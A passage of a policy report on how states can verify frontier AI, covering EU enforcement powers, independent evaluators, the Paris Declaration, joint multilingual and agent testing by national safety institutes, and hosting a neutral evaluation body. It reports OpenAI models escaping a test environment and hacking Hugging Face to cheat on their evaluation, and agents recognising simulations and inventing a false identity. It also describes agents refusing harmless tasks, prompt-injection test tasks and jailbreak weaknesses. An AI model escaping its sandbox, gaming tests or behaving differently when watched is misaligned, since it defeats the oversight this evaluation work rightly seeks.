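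The detailed rules of July 2026 make these powers much harder to evade. A company may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, so the company cannot comply by providing a version too slow to test. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

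These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which gives it a financial reason to admit evaluators it would prefer to keep out.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks. It has few people for anything more ambitious than such requests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*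 cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but the office's own staff still have to decide what to ask for and judge whether the answer is adequate.

Schwab and colleagues discuss policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. The September episode suggests how a confrontation might begin. If the US government asked a company to withhold a model that the EU had demanded, the company would have to refuse one of them. The EU could impose a large fine, but it would risk American retaliation, and European businesses that relied on the model might lose access to it. The legal right exists, but its value will remain uncertain until the Commission uses it against an unwilling company.

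Few other non-frontier states have even a legal right to access models. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Ninety mention self-assessment, while only thirty allow for an independent third party. Six are in binding law, and only two of these, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law, apply to the company that built the model. The Korean provision is borderline at best, since the study does not count it as a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Even Article 55 does not require a third party to do the testing.

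Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would create binding duties, but none has passed. Switzerland, the most neutral candidate for inspecting the great powers, has no provisions on evaluating general-purpose models. Most existing provisions elsewhere name a type of test but don't specify what result would count as a failure, which makes it difficult to verify that a company has passed.

A smaller market can use its purchasing power instead. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass tests before release, and again after a major update. It binds only companies that choose to sell to the government. But governments that bought jointly and insisted on the same tests might have some influence without passing a new law. They would usually get test results for the product they were buying, though, rather than access to the strongest model the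 company had built.

### Relying on private evaluators

A state without its own access to models can rely on organisations that have it. The best known are METR, an American non-profit, and Apollo Research in London. Both test frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers.

An incident at OpenAI shows where such an organisation could help. In July 2026, two of the company's models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in another firm's software and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI confirmed the break-in, and Stan reported that the models broke in to cheat on their own evaluation.

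To explain why models behave like this, an investigator needs records of what they did and wrote during the test, which customers could not get through a public interface. A private evaluator could examine those records and publish its own account, so that foreign governments would not have to rely on the company's. But this would work only if the company had kept the records and was willing to show them.

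One way to reduce that dependence is to place evaluators inside the company. In September, several heads of frontier companies called for this. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets out five conditions. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, including to the same systems, data and physical spaces, and should be able to talk to staff privately. They should control what they publish, subject only to time-limited redactions for matters such as security and privacy. The company should not own them, be a significant customer of theirs for other work or pay them according to their findings. It should admit several organisations with different expertise.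 It should not be able to punish evaluators for an unflattering conclusion by suing them or leaving them without funds.

These conditions would give outsiders the deepest kind of access in the table, but under the letter, the company decides whom to admit. The conditions matter more to a foreign government than to the company, because the company can check claims about its own model. A government that reads the evaluator's report has to trust both the evaluator and the redactions. If every embedded organisation were American, a Chinese or even a European official might reasonably ask whether those organisations would publish a finding that embarrassed Washington.

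Governments can deal with part of this problem by hiring evaluators themselves. According to Schwab and colleagues, METR has a contract with the EU AI Office to help with methods for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI. The Commission then decides what questions to ask, and it can use its legal powers to get access that a private organisation could not. But people who are both experienced and independent are hard to find. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts between that expert and AI companies over at least the previous twelve months. An evaluator's access agreement with a developer might therefore count against it, even though the evaluator gained its experience through that agreement.

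Private evaluators must also follow the laws of their home countries. A US order barring foreign access would not exclude METR, but Apollo could lose its access at the same time as the UK institute. A state that wants a backup source of evidence should probably pay for evaluators in more than one country.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

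Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training or internal use. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

The last phrase greatly weakens the promise. A company that already gives an outside evaluator a few days with each model can carry on as before, and a company that does not has not clearly agreed to start. The wording could even allow the arrangement the White House sought in September, under which companies withheld models from Britain until American agencies had finished. A verifier could not easily show that a signatory had broken the promise, because the declaration does not specify which models, which evaluators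 or what level of access.

The promise on shutdown is easier to check. An inspector could ask a company to demonstrate that it can stop a model during training. The promise to disclose known risks can also be checked, but only by someone who can compare the public account with internal records. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. That would help states with no access of their own, unless the companies classify most of the findings as sensitive.

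The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google's absence is awkward for Britain, which signed and is home to Google DeepMind. Australia, Singapore and South Korea are not on the Dutch government's list of signatories either.

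CeSIA, a French AI safety group, fairly criticized the declaration as weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk, gives no deadline for independent evaluation and creates no body to check compliance. On incidents, the parties committed to sharing information and to reporting and early-warning systems, but they left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. The declaration's defenders could reply that a stricter text would have had fewer signatures, and that nine companies have now accepted outside evaluation in principle. Governments will still have to negotiate access, but they can cite that acceptance when they do.

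### When a favour can be withdrawn

The September interruption illustrates the risk of relying on goodwill. A state might spend years building an institute and then lose access to the models it most needs to examine. The usual reply is that useful testing gives developers a reason to maintain access. A developer that shuts out the UK institute loses skilled testers who find flaws before attackers do, as well as a government's confirmation that it takes safety seriously. These losses grow as the two work together more often.

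This view has some merit. The institute regained access within weeks, and on 23 October it and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident. But nobody has shown that the institute's usefulness caused the reversal. The Straits Times presents it as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety, and notes that two days before the news broke, President Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents.

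The reply also depends on who is withdrawing access, as some invented figures show. Suppose a developer gains 10 from each round of testing and loses 2 through delay and the risk of leaks, for a net gain of 8. Its government then threatens a penalty of 50 if it shares its next model with the institute. If refusing the institute would end the relationship, the developer would lose the tests of that model and nine later ones, worth 80 in total, so it should share the model and accept the penalty. But if the institute would return for the following model, the developer would lose only 8 by refusing, so it should obey its government.

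The second case is more realistic. An institute that exists to test frontier models can hardly punish a company for withholding one model by refusing to test another. Repeated testing therefore protects the institute fairly well against a developer's own reluctance, but much less well against pressure from the developer's government. Lasting penalties for refusing access would have to come from others, such as large customers that insist on independent tests or a regulator that fines the company. The institute could also, at almost no cost, publish a list of the models it requested but did not receive.

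A tester that depends on invitations may also soften its findings to be invited back. The UK institute's report on Mythos 5 is some evidence against this, because it was unflattering to both Anthropic and the institute. Anthropic withheld its next model a few weeks later, but the press reports attribute that to a request from the White House. A smaller institute that relied on a single developer might be more cautious.

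Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should do more work that does not depend on privileged access. Other national institutes, including in the United States, already use its open-source testing software, Inspect, and the institute could help set the standards by which Britain certifies private evaluators. Such work would keep its staff skilled and its tools influential while access is interrupted. Once a developer sells a model in Britain, the institute can also test it as a customer, but it would lose the chance to examine the model early and without safeguards.

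A right to test would require new legislation. A British law could apply to companies that sell in the country and to Google DeepMind's staff in London, so it would make access to many models more secure. It would help less with access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations. In such a case, a government can threaten to close its market to the company's other products, but that is much more drastic than setting a condition on the sale of the model itself.

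## What networks of safety institutes have done together

An institute that depends on a company's invitation might hope to achieve more by working with institutes in other countries. The main forum for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Google DeepMind counts as American, the United States is the only frontier state among them.

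The members launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, they dropped "safety" from the name, made the science of measuring AI their focus, and made Britain coordinator. A press release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American government is more open about its national interest. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American member institute, writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the United States takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

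The network appears to decide by consensus. Neither announcement mentions a vote, and the members publish the points they agree on separately from unsettled questions. If decisions do require consensus, any one member could probably keep a point off the agreed list.

Resources differ greatly between members. By Merchant's figures, the British institute has almost 18 times the budget of the Australian one. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no public record of dedicated computing power. The paper also estimated how many authors each member contributed to the network's July 2025 report: 14 from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from the UK, nine from Canada, seven from South Korea, six from France, four each from the EU and Kenya, and three from Japan.

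Those numbers are weak evidence of the institutes' size. Australia had no safety institute until June 2026, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names five outside organisations that supplied expertise, including a university institute and two security companies.

### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. One contained school maths problems, another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, and the third covered fourteen languages. The institutes knew that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. But according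 to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they wanted to learn how to run and compare tests together.

On the maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the United States. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how long they allowed the model's reasoning to be. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2 per cent.

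The three teams deliberately used different instructions on the reading test. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The Singaporean team gave basic instructions and four worked examples, and the model scored 77.5. The British team gave basic instructions without examples, and the model scored 73.3.

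If a company had pledged to pause development once a model scored 80 on that test, it would have to stop under the American result but could continue under the British one, even though neither institute would have made a mistake. A pledge tied to a test score therefore has to specify the instructions, the number of examples and the scoring method. Otherwise the company can choose the version of the test that suits it.

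The American institute ran the language test alone and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But it had given the model worked examples only in English, which may have contributed to the gap. When the members discussed the results, they concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, in which the institutes worked with native speakers to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules).

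*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the models on its own testing software, Moonshot, and how a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People at the institutes then reviewed the responses in the languages they knew. When they disagreed with the judging model, their judgement was used.

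On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, and within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts. The models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, which the institutes had not expected.

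Any verifier that wants to test on a large scale needs a reliable judging model, because people take much longer to read thousands of responses. The judging model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. These disagreements most often arose when the tested model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For instance, when asked whether a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test, one model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judging model accepted this response because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

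Human judgement also varied with the reviewers' circumstances. Canada translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but its reviewers judged the responses by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By those standards, some prompts that were meant to be malicious no longer were. Two states could therefore agree on what a response said but disagree about whether it broke a rule.

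Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. The tests used Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and an internal French benchmark, and produced more than 130,000 test samples. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether the model's hacking ability depended on the language. This time the members agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time later. The same announcement warns against taking the results as a sign that any system is safe or ready for release.

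### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two agents, one with closed weights and one with open weights, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was vague or risky enough that an agent might leak information by accident. The tools were simulated, so a failure could not hurt anyone.

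The closed agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open one about 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than in the February exercise, although the models and tasks were different. They also overstate the danger, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or, on the vague tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in one of these failures. An agent may also fail to commit fraud only because it cannot use the tools, so its results are weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

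The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46 per cent by about 8 points in either direction. The closed agent's results ranged from 33 to 57 per cent across languages, and many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Two other models acted as judges. One disagreed with the human reviewers on an average of about 23 per cent of tasks, and the other on about 28 per cent. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In at least seven cases in English, an agent seemed to recognise it was in a simulation. One invented a false identity for a US social security application and then recommended using such simulations responsibly. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

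Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models, using Cybench and a second public benchmark. They varied one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. One model became less accurate as they increased the randomness of its output, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. South Korea varied the same setting in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant difference. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a setting that suits one model will suit another.

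The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but a verifier who looked only at the scores might have reported that a model lacked an ability when a bug had partly caused the failure.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

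Adan and colleagues read the three reports and recorded what each member did. Their counts, in the middle columns below, include members that led only one part of an exercise.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Ran the main language, fraud and leakage tests |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | Led the hacking tests |
| United States | 1 | 1 | Ran the first language test; absent from the third exercise |
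| Japan | 1 | 1 | Co-led the second exercise and repeated the Japanese tests |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | Repeated the Mandarin tests and ran hacking tests on agents |
| France | 0 | 1 | Supplied a hacking benchmark and tried another grading prompt |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Tested the effects of randomness and model size |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | Ran hacking tests on agents |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi |
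| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Analysed Kiswahili and wrote ten fraud tasks |

Singapore is the best evidence that a state can lead this work without a frontier laboratory. It had its own testing software and enough staff to run the same test in ten languages, write instructions for the other members' reviewers and analyse the results. The United States, which has frontier laboratories, did less in each exercise after the first.

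Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff reviewed responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. In the third, they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought risks that matter in Kenya into an international test. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained some authority over the design of the tests but none over the computing power, models and money they require. Neither Kenya nor Canada ran a model, so poverty is not the whole explanation. The reports do not show whether either country wanted to run one.

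This matters if a member doubts a result, because a verifier that cannot repeat a test has to trust one that can. Kenya, for example, would have had to ask Singapore to run the fraud tasks again. But the obstacle is fairly small for open-weight models. Moonshot is free to use and the prompts from the second exercise are public, so a state with modest hardware could repeat much of that work without anyone's permission. One African project studied by Adan and colleagues, from the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, needed only about 20 hours of processor time, although it tested speech recognition rather than large language models.

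### Agreeing on methods

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement about evaluations that the members published in February 2026. Several respond to problems in the joint exercises. The members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, report enough detail for others to repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and check transcripts for faults. Evaluators should also say whether they tried to get the model's best or typical performance. Differences in this choice were the main reason scores differed on the 2024 reading test.

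The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability being tested could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a complete AI product rather than the model inside it. Secrecy is the hardest of these for verification, because a developer can prepare for a test that outsiders can repeat exactly.

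A longer best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July at a meeting in Seoul. It gives private evaluators step-by-step advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and finding errors. It also distinguishes consistent scoring from consistent instructions, which the early exercises had mixed up. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may need to give different models different instructions, because a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model can do. They should record each change they make and its effect on the score, and check automatic scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers.

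Two institutes could follow this advice and still get scores as far apart as 73.3 and 82.7. But each would now have to explain its choices, so a third institute could tell which score applied to the question at hand.

The document covers only automated tests that someone else has already designed, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out agents, referring readers to guidance by others. Omitting agents is a serious gap for safety work, given the incidents with agents at OpenAI and the British institute that came to light in the same month.

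Individual members have begun to answer some of the open questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of their papers. Singapore wrote about testing complete products, and Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France advised institutes with little money to start with a light test and go further only if it finds something. The members plan to work on agents next, but Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint exercise published by October 2026, fifteen months after the third.

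### Does joint testing amount to verification?

By a strict definition, the network has not yet verified anything, because none of its three exercises checked whether a developer had kept a commitment. Every tested model that the network named was already public, so no company had to give special access to it. The network did not name the closed agent in the third exercise.

The members also withheld which model got which score. The February 2025 results show that the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and that one did better by more than 11 points, but not which one. Withholding this may have made it easier to concentrate on methods. It also meant that neither company had to answer for its result, and that a government choosing between the two models could not tell from the results which was safer.

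The results are also not binding, and a company that ignored them would face no penalty from the network. Developers do read them, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cited the finding of weak jailbreak protections in a 2026 brief. The network's work is most likely to gain legal force through a member that already has legal authority. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the AI Office could draw on the network's methods to interpret those terms.

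Defenders of the network can reply that states need common methods before they can accept each other's findings. The first exercise supports this argument. Three friendly governments tested a public model on school maths problems with nothing at stake, and their scores still differed by 6.5 points until they compared code. If American and Chinese evaluators got such different results while checking a treaty, each side might accuse the other of cheating. It is much better to find these problems beforehand, among institutes willing to show each other their mistakes.

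The network's shared methods are useful, but they do not give an institute access to an unreleased model or show that a company has presented its real one. A developer could also cheat by training its model on the many questions the network has published. The network's best-practice document recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. A verifier would therefore need public rules for running and scoring a test, and questions the developer has never seen. Members could write those questions in their own languages to make them harder to guess.

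The network could move closer to verification without any new access. Members could choose a developer's specific claim about a model on sale, such as how often it refuses a certain kind of request. Several institutes could then test the claim separately and name the model when they publish their results. The developer would find a false claim hard to defend, because it would have to explain why institutes in several countries had all got it wrong.

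### China's absence

China is not a member. This limits what the network can contribute to any agreement between the two frontier powers, because China has no reason to accept the findings of a group that the United States helped to found and uses to "counter authoritarian influence".

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief written before the network's launch, compared three groups that might write safety standards. A group of like-minded states, nearly the same as the network's present membership, rated high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. Adding China would raise legitimacy to medium and lower speed to medium, while expertise would stay high. A group open to all would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and short of experts. The brief suggested that the group with China begin with procedures that build trust,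 such as accident response plans, while the like-minded states worked on safety thresholds.

Members of the network can still test models that Chinese companies publish as open weights, as they did with Llama. Chinese researchers can also download Moonshot and repeat the network's published tests, which would give them a reason to take a result seriously even if they distrusted the institutes behind it. This works only for published models and tests. Checking a secret training run or an unreleased model would require an arrangement that included China from the start.

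### What a small state gains from membership

Membership gives a small state practice, tools and contacts that would be expensive to acquire alone. Its staff learn to run or review tests alongside more experienced teams, and it has a say in the methods that private evaluators may later use. It can also make sure that someone tests models in its own languages. The third exercise covered Hindi and Telugu, but India has no institute in the network, and no Indian institute helped design the exercise or check the results.

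Membership in the network does not give a state access to frontier models before release, which still depends on each institute's arrangements with companies. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain, which was then the network's coordinator, even though the American institute is also a member. Kenya should therefore not expect membership to protect its access.

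Adan and colleagues propose changes that would make smaller members more independent. Each participant would lead the work on at least one type of harm, including the scoring. It would get computing power and direct access to the models, and it could publish its own findings and keep using the tools it had helped to build. Companies might object that giving more laboratories access to closed models increases the chance of a leak. Open-weight models, which the network has mostly used so far, do not carry that risk, so for them the changes would mainly require computing power and training.

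The change would probably improve the tests as well. Automatic judges did badly in Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice this, but had no authority to change the judges' instructions and rerun the test.

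## Hosting a neutral evaluation body

A permanent international body with its own staff and computers could give countries like Kenya more say over how tests are scored, because no single member would own the platform. A country without a frontier laboratory could host it.

### What a host provides

Vienna and The Hague have long hosted bodies that check whether states comply with treaties. Vienna hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the commission that runs the network for detecting nuclear tests, and The Hague hosts the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each body has a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets out what the host country must provide. Austria signed its agreement with the IAEA in 1957, and the Netherlands signed its agreement with the OPCW in 1997.

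These agreements give the organisation a legal existence in the host country, so it can hire staff, sign contracts and own property. They also protect it from the host. Austrian police may not enter the IAEA's headquarters without the consent of its Director General, and Austrian courts have no authority over its archives. Staff cannot be sued or prosecuted for what they say, write or do in their official work unless the organisation waives their immunity.

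Immunity for an AI evaluation body would stop a developer from suing an evaluator in the host's courts over an unflattering report, and would stop a competitor from using a court order to obtain test records. It would apply only where governments had agreed to it, so an evaluator who flew to California to visit a company would need similar protection from the United States.

The host also has to protect the body from espionage. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and the Netherlands expelled them. A body that held unreleased AI models would be at least as attractive a target, so its host would need a capable counter-intelligence service. The host would also need enough chips and electricity to run the models, and developers would have to trust how it ran sensitive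 tests.

Host states usually pay some of the costs. Austria built the Vienna International Centre, which opened in 1979, and charges the organisations there one schilling a year in rent, now seven euro cents. But few small states could afford to give away a computing cluster for frontier models, which costs far more than an office building.

### Why hosting is not control

A host state gains jobs and prestige but little influence over findings. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but no Director General has been Austrian. Austria pays less than 1 per cent of the agency's regular budget, while the United States pays about a quarter. The member states approve the budget and the appointment of the Director General.

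The OPCW's early history shows that a powerful member can have more influence over an organisation than its host. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, and threatened to withhold its contributions. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have weakened the argument for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. No headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, the host state, could have protected him.

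A host can still obstruct a body's work, mainly by controlling the border. Headquarters agreements oblige the host to admit staff and delegates, including those from countries with which it has poor relations, but the host may refuse. In 1988 the United States denied a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York, so the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. An AI body whose host kept out Chinese engineers would also have to move its work, which would be much harder because it would mean relocating a computing cluster.

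### The Call for Control

The clearest political support for a new body came on 21 September 2026, in a statement led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
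2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

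The third request is cautious. A government can explore creating an institution for years without doing so, and the institution could enable verification by approving other people's tests without running any itself. The first request is bolder because the signatories want testing before release to be mandatory, whereas the Paris Declaration of November asked companies only to support evaluation where appropriate.

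The founding signatories came from twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The president of the European Commission also signed. None of the twenty countries has a frontier developer. Others could still sign the statement after its launch. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the number of countries at more than 30 by 13 October.

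*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the day after the launch, reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The American absence was deliberate. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology when the statement came out. Only five of the ten members of the safety institutes' network were founders, and Britain, the network's coordinator, was not, so the new institution could not simply take over the network.

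### Canada's board and Britain's compact

In September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke to other leaders about his proposal for a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea of an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts. Asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. By 3 December, Solomon was more insistent, saying that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

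The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. It has a small secretariat in Basel and cannot inspect banks. Its members, which include the United States and China, agree on standards, and national regulators apply them. An AI board on this model would not need a treaty, so governments could create it quickly. But it would learn about frontier companies mainly from American and Chinese regulators, so the other members would remain as dependent as before.

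Carney has at least raised the subject with China's leadership. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, and that Canada's account of the meeting mentions closer cooperation but no mechanism or timetable. The article also cites an AFP report that Carney proposed methods of monitoring and shared lessons from AI incidents. No one has yet published a design for the board that specifies whether it would test models.

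Britain is working through the G20 instead. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The plan's main attraction is that both frontier powers, the United States and China, belong to the G20. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both on board. However, the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff, so another organisation would have to carry out any lasting checks. Britain has also agreed to work on international AI governance with Norway, whose prime minister helped lead the Call. The two plans could eventually be combined, with the Call's institution checking the commitments made in the compact.

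An American-led body is the main rival to all of these. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led standards body that would vet models before release and could slow the industry if needed. It would be based on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would probably get access to American models sooner than an international body, but foreign governments would have to accept findings from an institution that answered to the US government.

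Carney has not always ruled out a coalition led by the United States. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* relays a report that at the G7 summit in June he agreed the United States could lead one on AI.

### Who might host it

China has made the most concrete offer to host an international AI body, though not one designed for evaluation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement for China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and that its headquarters would probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Even if it took up evaluation, American developers would be very unlikely to send unreleased models to Shanghai.

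Neither Switzerland nor Singapore appears to have publicly offered to host a neutral evaluation body by early December 2026. Switzerland could do so easily, since it already hosts dozens of international organisations in Geneva and has a law that governs their privileges. The first UN dialogue on AI governance took place there in July, and the country is due to host the next global AI summit in 2027. But Switzerland was not a founding signatory of the Call, and the Crypto AG affair counts against its reputation for neutrality. For decades, the American and German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to other governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Given that history, Chinese officials could reasonably ask to inspect the building that would house the evaluation body.

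Singapore signed the Call and has the most experience of running joint tests. The Netherlands also signed and can follow the example of the OPCW, which it hosts, but it is a NATO member. Kenya is a less obvious candidate because it lacks the computing power to run frontier models. However, Nairobi already hosts the UN's environment programme, and basing the body there would show poorer states that it belonged to them too.

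An evaluation body's office and computers can be in different countries. The World Anti-Doping Agency has its legal seat in Lausanne and its headquarters in Montreal. An AI body could likewise have its secretariat in Geneva or Nairobi and the laboratory that houses its computers in Singapore. This would need two host agreements, but neither host could shut down the whole body by itself.

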